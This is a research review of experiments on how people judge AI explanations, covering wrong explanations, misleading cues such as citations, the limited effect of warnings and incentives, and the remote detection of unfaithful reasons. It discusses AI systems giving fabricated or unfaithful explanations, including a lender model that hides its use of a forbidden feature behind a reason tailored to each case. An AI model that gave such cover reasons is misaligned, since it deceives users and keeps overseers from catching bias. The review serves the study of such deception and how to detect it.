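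When non-experts were wrong at first and the program was right, mismatched photographs also made them less likely to accept its correction, by 26 percentage points. The difference for experts was 16 points, which was not statistically significant. People seem to have treated a mismatch as a reason to doubt the answer, whether or not the answer was right. In the experiment, mismatches were equally common with right and wrong answers, so a mismatch alone didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. In ordinary use, mismatches may be more common with wrong answers, and doubting a mismatched answer would then be a better rule.

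The experiment shows little about whether non-experts can resist wrong advice. On their own, they identified about 7% of the birds correctly, so wrong advice could have led them to abandon a right answer only about two dozen times.

### Learning from a wrong explanation

People who don't notice that an explanation is wrong may remember it and use it later. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this in August 2024 with 160 people, who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without help, then six more alone. The help came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its answers were always right.

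There were four groups of 40 people. One had no help, one saw only the answers, one saw answers with correct explanations, and one saw answers with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations described features of the wrong styles. The researchers chose features that participants could not rule out by looking at the building, though participants could click a button to read a description of each style.

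| Help | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| **Answers only** | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| **Correct explanations** | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| **Incorrect explanations** | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The advice was always right, so the first column also shows how often people in the three groups with help agreed with it. People who read incorrect explanations disagreed with 14% of the answers, compared with 7.5% for people who read correct ones. Some may have noticed that an explanation was wrong and distrusted the answer, while others may have believed the explanation and picked the style it actually described. Average trust ratings were similar with incorrect explanations (47%) and correct ones (49%), so they give no sign that people noticed the errors.

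There is only weak evidence for the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 9.2 percentage points lower in the final test than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The group with correct explanations had already scored about 6.7 points higher before anyone received help, which accounts for most of the gap. From the first test to the last, scores rose by 13.7 points with correct explanations, 13.8 with answers only and 11.2 with incorrect explanations.

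On these figures, even correct explanations taught people no more than the answers did. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found something similar in another image classification task, where explanations improved people's performance while they had help but did not notably improve it afterwards. The explanations also made people more likely to repeat the program's wrong predictions. In the pension experiment, people did learn from real explanations, perhaps because a simple rule such as "a long lifespan means filing later" is easier to apply to new cases than a description of a building.

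People's own descriptions of the three styles give better, though still modest, evidence that some people learned the wrong features from the incorrect explanations instead of rejecting them. At the end, everyone described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for accuracy. People who had read incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference between them and people who had read correct explanations was smaller and not significant.

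*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that studies like those of birds and buildings don't show whether more correct explanations help people better understand how an AI system decides. Someone could learn to recognise every Art Deco building from GPT-4o's explanations without knowing whether GPT-4o had used the features it described.

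## Which cues do people go by?

Readers usually can't see how a system produced its output, so they judge its explanation by cues, such as its tone or whether its reasons match their own. A cue can expose unfaithful explanations only if it turns up more often in them than in faithful ones. Many cues tell readers about something else:

| Cue | Could it expose an unfaithful explanation? |
|---|---|
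| **Agreement with one's own reasoning** | No. It shows that the reasons are plausible. |
| **Knowing the answer** | No. It shows whether the answer is right. |
| **Citations and statistics** | Rarely. Readers can use them to check facts, but the system may not have used those facts. |
| **Tone, length and format** | No. They can be the same whatever produced the output. |
| **Contradictions** | Sometimes. Two incompatible accounts of how a system reached one output can't both be faithful. |
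| **Information the system did not have** | Yes. It can't have influenced the output. |
| **Failed predictions** | Yes. If an explanation mentions only an applicant's income, but changing the applicant's university changes the decision, the explanation has left something out. |

### Knowing the answer

The largest body of evidence on cues comes from *When AI Persuades*, in which Fan, Zhang and Yuan showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, with an AI system's answer and a short explanation for every question. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. People rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

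A language model wrote all the explanations to justify answers it had been given, so even those for right answers were fabricated. The researchers also discarded the least convincing explanations. The experiment therefore shows what makes people trust a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, but not whether they can recognise an unfaithful explanation.

| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings | Trust, right answers | Trust, wrong answers |
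|---|---|---|---|
| **The explanation** | 65% | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| **Own knowledge** | 21% | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| **Attitude to AI** | 13% | 3.98 | 4.03 |

Fan and colleagues' main finding is that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally when they went by the explanation, but this leaves out a third of the ratings. Across all ratings, trust averaged about 4.8 for right answers and 4.4 for wrong ones, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. People did tell right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly.

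People who relied on their own knowledge did much better, but they presumably chose this reason when they knew the subject, so others might not have done as well by consulting theirs. Even these people's average trust in wrong answers was above the middle of the scale. Some may have been confidently mistaken. Others may have taken the option "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation" to refer to the AI's answer.

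Someone who knows the answer can also judge it without reading the explanation, so this cue is no help with faithfulness.

### Difficulty and field

People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones depended heavily on the question:

| Questions | Trust, right answers | Trust, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| **Medium** | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| **Hard** | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| **Politics and history** | 5.00 | 3.71 |
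| **Social sciences and law** | 5.04 | 3.92 |
| **Mathematics and logic** | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| **Physical sciences and engineering** | 4.76 | 4.68 |
| **Biology and health** | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| **Business and management** | 4.56 | 5.07 |

On hard questions, and in two of the six fields, people trusted explanations of wrong answers more than explanations of right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an explanation when they can't check the answer. That would explain why people might trust both kinds equally, but not why they trusted explanations of wrong answers more.

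The answers themselves may be responsible. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and the right answer to a hard question can be surprising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal without any explanations. Its 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model, and agreed with 78% of the model's wrong answers but only 67% of its right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. Adding explanations raised agreement to 83% for wrong answers and 78% for right ones, and people rated the justifications for both almost identically (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

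Fan and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't separate the appeal of a wrong answer from the appeal of its explanation. The fields may also have differed in difficulty. An unusually large share of the right answers came from the three fields where people trusted right answers least, which shrinks the overall gap. Weighting the fields equally raises the gap from 0.37 to about 0.45.

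### Differences between people

Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted right answers only 0.14 points more than wrong ones. The gap was about half a point in each age group from 25 to 64, and 1.07 points among those aged 65 and over, though there were only five of them. It was about 0.2 points for people without a bachelor's degree and 0.5 to 0.6 for those with one. Older and more educated people more often said they had relied on their own knowledge, which may explain their larger gaps.

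Age and education are hard to separate in this sample. The researchers recruited partly at a US university, and 84 of the 205 participants were under 25, so many of those without a degree were probably still studying for one.

Fan and colleagues also list people who already trusted AI among the most vulnerable. Those who strongly trusted AI were readier to trust any answer, but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gave wrong answers a high average rating of 4.61 and right answers 5.78. This gap of 1.17 points was the largest for any attitude to AI, while people who strongly distrusted AI had almost no gap.

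### Agreement with one's own reasoning

Many people check whether an explanation gives the reasons they would have given. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, watched eight people do this with the kind of hotel reviews that Lai and Tan had used. A simple program that gives each word a weight had learned that "Chicago" pointed to a fake review, because fake reviews of Chicago hotels tended to repeat the hotel's full name, including the city.

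The participants judged eight reviews, each shown with the program's verdict and with the words that counted most toward it highlighted. All eight participants found the highlights confusing. "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted," one said. Some ignored the highlights, and others invented reasons for them that differed from person to person and had nothing to do with the program. The highlights were faithful, since the words came directly from the program's weights, but they were implausible.

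The participants then saw the highlights again with a sentence about each word, for example that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. Seven of the eight accepted the sentences that matched their own rules of thumb and rejected the rest. Qu and colleagues call this calibrated trust, but that seems too favorable, because people's own rules of thumb are a poor standard for judging other rules. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who judged such reviews without help did about as well as guessing.

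The sentences were also less faithful than the highlights. They were guesses generated by language models from a list of the program's words, while the program itself had only word weights and no category for brand names. Even so, in an earlier experiment with 220 people, those who saw such sentences became better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who saw only the words.

The same cue probably explains why people lost trust in an animal classifier when the boxes on its photographs marked the background. Checking whether the reasons logically support the answer takes a little more effort. Danry and colleagues found that it gave people some protection against deceptive explanations of false headlines. But even when the reasons support the answer, the system may not have used them to reach it.

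### Citations and statistics

In nearly every field that Fan and colleagues tested, people placed more trust in explanations with references or statistics. In mathematics and logic, formal proofs raised trust about as much.

Citations can make people trust an answer more even when they are irrelevant to it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

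People could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, but did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). They may have seen that the pages were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

Kim and colleagues also added links to some answers. All the links were real and relevant, yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the model was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Checking a source can therefore help people catch errors, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

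Neither experiment shows that citations help people judge faithfulness. Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT write each answer, then searched the web for pages to go with it. Kim and colleagues attached links from one AI service to answers written by another. Even the relevant sources played no part in producing the answers. A reader could follow every link, confirm every fact and still wrongly believe that the answer came from those sources. One person Kim and colleagues interviewed expressed this belief, saying that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source".

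### Who looks at the evidence?

People check much more when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Everyone could open, on the same screen, two documents the system had used. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

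Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52% and their own knowledge in 20%. Those who trusted the system less were more likely to say they had used the evidence (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Those who trusted the system more were more likely to mention the explanation (0.26).

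These correlations are weak. The researchers measured trust at the end, so people may have lost trust because of what they read in the documents. The analysis may also contain a mistake. The paper reports that people with more trust followed the system more often overall, but less often within each of the three groups. That is hardly possible given that the groups had similar levels of trust and reliance.

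People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1. Because d′ was nearly the same in all three groups, the explanations made no visible difference to how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones. The documents may account for this fairly good performance, but every group had them, so the experiment can't confirm it. People who got an explanation did read less, with 55% to 57% opening every document, compared with 83% of those who got none.

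Some participants compared the explanation with the documents and noticed when the two didn't match. This is a good way to check whether an explanation misrepresents its evidence, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. The system may have misread a document and faithfully reported that misreading, or it may have given an accurate summary that had no influence on its verdict.

Participants also looked for signs that the documents were reliable, since the researchers had removed the sources' names. One wrote that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually persuaded them to side with the AI. This participant could not tell whether the sources were respectable, so the numbers alone must have given that impression.

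### Tone, length and format

Fan and colleagues found that a neutral tone generally earned more trust than flattery or sympathy, particularly on technical subjects. Visual formatting mattered little except in mathematics and logic, where it raised trust.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how an explanation's length and expressions of certainty affect people's confidence in an answer. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and people estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were also more confident when the explanation sounded certain.

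The certainty an explanation expresses can become a useful cue if designers match its wording to the model's confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these help predict which answers are right. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched these probabilities, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. "I am not sure" is then a faithful report of the model's confidence, though the reasons that follow may still be unfaithful. Readers also can't tell from the wording alone whether a designer has matched it to the model's confidence.

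Format can affect whether people take an explanation to be faithful. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they understood its explanations. Nine thought the explanations were at least partly faithful to how ChatGPT had reached its answers. Four pointed to the step-by-step layout, and two to the presence of sources. After reading worked steps, one of them said it was "very clear" how ChatGPT had arrived at the answer. But a model can write out steps for an answer it reached in another way, as the addition example showed.

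Three interviewees who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers. One said developers had trained ChatGPT to produce answers that look like explanations because people find those useful. This suspicion is well informed, but it applies equally to every explanation, so it doesn't help users tell which ones are unfaithful.

### Contradictions

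In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers thought most people could notice such contradictions.

People agreed with wrong answers 73% of the time when there was no explanation, 83% when the explanation did not contradict itself, and 70% when it did. The contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but most people still accepted the answer. Only 19 of the 308 participants wrote that they had disagreed with the model because it contradicted itself. These results depend on just three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

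A contradiction of this kind shows that something in the text is false, which is a good reason to doubt the answer. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, because an explanation can accurately describe inconsistent reasoning. Contradictions between separate accounts of how a system works are stronger evidence of that, but readers have to compare several explanations to find them, as one participant in the Eurovision study by Spillner and colleagues did.

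### Testing an explanation against the system

In the Eurovision study, some of the program's supposed reasons described music it had no access to. This is the strongest cue in the table, and the participants could also have used it, but none of them pointed it out. Users of most AI systems would find it even harder to apply, because they don't know exactly what information the system has.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes judging an explanation by whether it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. A chatbot user can try this by changing a detail that the explanation presents as decisive, or one that it doesn't mention, and asking again to see whether the answer fits what the explanation led them to expect.

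People don't seem to be good at predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanation of the original answer raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions, an accuracy gain that small could easily be due to chance. Either the explanations contained little information about the model's behaviour, or people failed to use it.

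*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a test in which 200 participants could not go by plausibility. They predicted a simulated AI's decisions about artificial data, where neither knowledge of the subject nor visual intuition could help. The explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Some of these differences did not change how well people predicted the decisions. People could therefore miss a drop in quality even without plausible reasons to distract them.

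In both experiments, the researchers asked people to make predictions. Participants in the experiments on persuasive explanations and fact-checking could not change a detail and run the system again. Participants in the citation experiment could have done so, because they chose their own questions, but Ding and colleagues did not report whether anyone did. These experiments therefore don't show how often people would think to test an explanation this way.

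## Do incentives, effort or training help?

People may miss a bad explanation because they don't look closely enough, and money, prompts and delays can help with that. If they miss it because they can't recognise a bad explanation, only better knowledge or an easier check can help.

Vasconcelos et al. argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against what they gain by being right. Accepting the answer takes no effort. Checking becomes worthwhile if an explanation makes it much easier than solving the task alone, or if a right answer pays well. If checking the explanation takes as long as solving the task, the explanation should make no difference. This is close to the usual reading of the copier study, that people listened to the reason only when the favour was large.

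### Mazes

Five experiments with 731 people tested this using mazes that each had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated program named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the program's path highlighted. When the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

The researchers made the task harder by enlarging the maze, and made the explanation harder to check by replacing the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right, up"). In another experiment they paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The last column converts the paper's coefficients, which appear to be log-odds:

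| Comparison | Maze size | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted path instead of no explanation** | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
| **Highlighted path instead of no explanation** | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| **Highlighted path instead of no explanation** | 50 × 50 | Divided by about 6 |
| **Highlighted path instead of written directions** | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Divided by about 5 |
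| **50 cents instead of 1 cent** | 50 × 50 | Divided by about 2.5 |

Written directions described the same path as the highlighting but were no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People were also willing to give up about 2 cents more pay per maze for highlighted paths than for written directions.

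A larger bonus reduced acceptance of wrong answers less than an explanation that made the mistake easy to see did. Someone who accepted half of the wrong answers for 1 cent would accept about 28% of them for 50 cents. In the same experiment, a highlighted path divided the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 12, which would lower that person's rate from half to about 8%.

Highlighted paths also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more answers. The analysis of the bonus covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether better-paid people also rejected more right ones. That seems unlikely, because people can tell whether a maze answer is right by checking it carefully.

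The account has failed one test. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos et al. tested it on reading questions whose answers were somewhere in either one paragraph or five, and stopped early because they saw no large effect. They suggest that skimming five paragraphs was too easy for the highlights to save much effort. This explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

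These experiments support paying people to check answers. But no amount of money would help them learn whether the program chose its exit by following the highlighted path, because the maze doesn't show how the program chose.

### How long people look

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, who also ran the Eurovision study, found by accident that some people read little. For their 2025 paper, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, they asked people to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. The analysis covers 283 people. For each of 15 students, they made a prediction, saw a program's suggestion and then made a final choice. The suggestions were right 73% of the time. Most people also saw which facts about the student had supposedly influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

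People took a median of 5.9 seconds to make the final choice, and in 45% of cases they spent less than 5 seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the option that went against both the data and the program. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

That figure exaggerates the problem. The instruction came with the easiest case, in which every participant had already chosen correctly and the program agreed, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

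Disagreement was one of the best predictors of how long people looked at the advice. When the program agreed with their first choice, they took 54% as long as when it didn't. Compared with a suggestion alone, they took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with text, partly because text takes longer to read. People who had taken longer over their own choice also took longer over the advice. Neither experience with AI nor knowledge of the subject reliably affected the time.

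When people already agree with an answer, they are therefore especially likely to miss that its explanation is unfaithful. They may not read the explanation at all.

Looking longer didn't improve people's judgement. When the program disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, a d′ (sensitivity to whether the answer was right) of about 0.36. Text and bar charts made people much more likely to switch. But text didn't help people with no experience of AI tell right answers from wrong ones. With text, they switched to 77% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.1.

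*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that explanations people could explore by chatting seemed more persuasive than an ordinary dashboard and led to more overreliance. Engaging more with an explanation can simply expose people to more of its argument.

### Making people think first

A designer can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. Some people had to decide before they saw the program's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

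For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated program was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

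| Picking the ingredient | No program | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Correct when the program was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the program when it was wrong** | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped when the program was wrong but left overall performance about the same, so people must have done worse when it was right. The figures imply that when the program was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% without it. Forcing made people more sceptical, but they also got somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, with d′ rising from 0.2 to 0.5 on a rough calculation.

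The improvement disappears if the replacement must also be correct. The same calculation then gives a d′ of about 0.4 with or without forcing. Even with forcing, people who saw wrong advice did much worse than people who had no program.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. That is true of the full two-part choice. When the program was wrong, the first group improved reliably, from 2% to 11% correct, while the second group's change from 3% to 6% was not reliable. But both groups improved by similar amounts in picking the ingredient.

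The three kinds of forcing did not differ reliably, and the main results combine them, so the experiment is weak evidence about deciding first in particular. Everyone in the student study decided first, and they still switched to a third of the wrong suggestions that contradicted their choice. The longer they had spent on their own choice, the less likely they were to change it. This reluctance to switch could protect people from bad advice, but it could also keep them from correcting their own mistakes.

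The style of explanation may also undo the benefit of deciding first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people made their own choice and then read why the AI's was better. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people who read an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that deciding first protects people less when the explanation argues against their own choice, because such an argument is more persuasive.

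### Practice with feedback

Practice can teach people about the system, the task or themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) focused on teaching people about themselves. They gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system. Some participants first worked through a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained their mistakes.

The tutorial made people's estimates of their own ability more accurate. Those who had overestimated themselves had been ignoring good advice, and after the tutorial they relied on the system more appropriately. Those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the system. Overall, the tutorial did not reliably improve reliance or performance. It seems to have changed how readily people took advice without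 making them better at judging it.

Feedback about the system may be more useful if it is specific. He and colleagues cite a study by Chiang and colleagues in which a short lesson explained that a model may perform worse on some kinds of data. People then relied on the model less for data unlike its training data. Unlike general advice to be careful, a lesson like this teaches people when to be suspicious.

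Other tutorials use explanations as teaching material. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes lessons, built from a model's explanations, that helped people learn to spot fake hotel reviews. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), people practiced on ten reviews, each followed by the right answer and the program's explanation. They scored higher on a test afterward than on one before, but both tests used the same questions, so some of the gain could come from seeing them again. Both sets of lessons taught people to judge reviews rather than explanations.

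### Warnings

The easiest remedy is a sentence telling people to be careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a sentence in a study of 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each first attempt, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers made sure that half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

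One group saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information" under all of the advice. For a second group, the researchers coloured the words the model had been least certain of. A third group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. A control group got plain advice.

The main measure was a ratio:

share of right advice followed / share of wrong advice followed

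The ratio of the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice can rise just because they become more suspicious, even if they are no better at telling the two apart. Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.33 and a d′ of about 0.6. If they become more suspicious, they might follow 50% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice. The ratio would rise to about 1.8, but d′ would stay at about 0.6.

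The researchers also report separately how much of the right advice and how much of the wrong advice people followed. On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than the control group. Suspicion can't produce that pattern, so the disclaimer helped people tell right advice from wrong. The coloured words and the missing answer made people reject more wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice. The increase in rejected right advice wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that these two remedies mostly made people more sceptical.

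None of the three reliably improved the ratio for the jars, and none significantly improved people's final answers in either task. The evidence that the disclaimer works therefore comes from just two logic questions. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that always appears, and nobody in this experiment saw it more than four times.

The disclaimer was about the advice and didn't mention that the reasons might be false. Warnings about explanations themselves have had mixed results. Misleading summaries of the bail model still misled most of the law students who were warned, and the warning in the dog-breed experiment worked only when participants also had a tool for testing particular signals.

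### Explanations matched to the user's trust

A system could also intervene only when a user seems too trusting or too suspicious. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems in a row. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed invented patients. For each problem, people decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, decided again and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

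These trust ratings predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own when their trust was high, and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then added an argument for the AI's answer whenever trust fell below 5, or reasons to doubt the answer whenever trust rose above 8. They tested each separately, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors per group. The supporting arguments raised the accuracy of final decisions in low-trust cases by 10% to 19%, and the reasons for doubt raised it in high-trust cases by 8% to 20%. Always showing either kind worked less well and sometimes did harm.

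A forced 10-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions. The results cover problems on which the person and the model first disagreed:

| | No change | Matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice rejected when trust was low** | 65% | 44% |
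| **Wrong advice accepted when trust was high** | 56% | 42% |
| **Correct final decisions when trust was low or high** | 58% | 68% |

Matching makes suspicious people less sceptical, so it doesn't just increase scepticism. But a change in how readily people accept advice can reduce their mistakes without making them better at judging it. For example, a suspicious person with a d′ of 1 might follow 35% of right advice and 8% of wrong advice. If an explanation only makes this person readier to accept advice in general, those figures might rise to 69% and 31%. The error rates for rejecting right advice and following wrong advice would then add up to 62 percentage points instead of 73, with the same d′. The published results can't separate this effect from better judgement, though both help the user.

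The arguments in the main experiments were also fabricated. GPT-4o wrote one for every possible answer, while the simulated AI picked its answers partly at random. Explanations unrelated to how the AI reached its answers still helped people make better decisions. The reasons for doubt work rather like the second half of a two-sided explanation.

The method is also hard to use outside the laboratory, because people had to report their trust and learn the right answer after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead estimated trust from the record of answers, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported.

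### Training people to recognise unfaithful explanations

No published experiment appears to have trained people to recognise unfaithful explanations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) comes close to proposing such training. It says that many users don't know a language model's explanations can be unfaithful and suggests that AI literacy courses could correct this, but it doesn't test the idea. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, sorts the main remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. As the thesis describes them, neither group includes practice at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

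The closest evidence comes from comparing participants with and without experience of AI in the student study. Those with experience switched to 32% of the wrong suggestions and 47% of the right ones, while those without switched to 40% and 51%. The d′ was about 0.4 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, so the experienced participants were more sceptical but at most slightly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

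Knowing about AI can also bring false confidence. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested how well personnel managers understood explanations from recruitment software. Managers who knew more about AI valued the explanations more but understood them less well, which the researchers read as a possible sign of overconfidence. The study compared existing groups, so it can't show what effect a course would have. But it suggests that a course should be judged by testing the people who take it, because they may misjudge what they have learned.

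Telling people that explanations can be unfaithful would probably make them doubt faithful explanations as well as unfaithful ones. The first studies of fake-news games found a similar effect with headlines, as players became more doubtful of both true and false ones. To get better at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, people would need to practice on examples of both and get feedback on their answers. The teacher would need a collection of explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful.

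## Could anyone detect an unfaithful explanation from the outside?

Participants in most of these experiments saw each explanation once and could not question the system. They may have done badly because they were careless, or because a single explanation contains too little information to reveal its flaws. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) argue in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* that care is not enough to detect an unfaithful explanation when a system runs on someone else's computer and users see only its decisions and stated reasons.

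"Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem" compares a system that gives false reasons for its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames, say, their white shoes. Someone he turns away can check that their own shoes are white, but can't check whether he turns away everyone in white shoes.

### One explanation always passes

Software can do the same thing. It makes its decision using the forbidden feature, finds a rule that ignores that feature but gives this one person the same decision, and presents that rule as the explanation. Such a rule always exists because it has to fit only one case. Exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore the forbidden feature fit any given case.

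Suppose a lender secretly requires an income of £25,000 from applicants under 60 and £40,000 from everyone else:

| Applicant | Age | Income | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 62 | £32,000 | Refused | "We lend only to people who earn at least £40,000." |
| **Ben** | 45 | £50,000 | Approved | "You earn at least £40,000." |
| **Carl** | 45 | £32,000 | Approved | "You earn at least £25,000." |

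The reason Ann was given fits her income and her refusal, so she has no grounds to doubt it. Ben's case is also consistent with that reason. Carl's case shows that the reason is unfaithful, because he earns exactly what Ann does but was not refused.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if, like Ann's and Carl's, they match in every permitted feature but lead to different decisions. A program that uses a forbidden feature always produces at least one such pair. If it produced none, changing the forbidden feature would never change anyone's decision, so the program would not be using it.

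Comparing reasons as well as decisions can expose a lie sooner, and a precise false reason is easier to catch than a vague one. If the lender approved a 45-year-old who earned £35,000, that would also contradict the £40,000 rule. But if the lender had told Ann only that her income was too low, the approval would have been consistent with that reason, because the threshold could lie between £32,000 and £35,000.

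### Why a conflict is hard to find

A real lender may use dozens of features, and Carl must match Ann on every permitted one. Otherwise the lender can attribute his approval to his savings or his job. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million different applicants, and in the worst case only one pair among them conflicts.

The search is shorter if the bias is strong. Suppose the lender approves 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones who are otherwise identical, and never prefers the older of two matched applicants. Then 10% of matched pairs conflict. The number of pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one conflict is

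n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs that conflict. With p at 10%, 44 pairs are enough. If the lender approves only 5% of younger applicants and 4% of older ones, p falls to 1% and the search takes 459 pairs.

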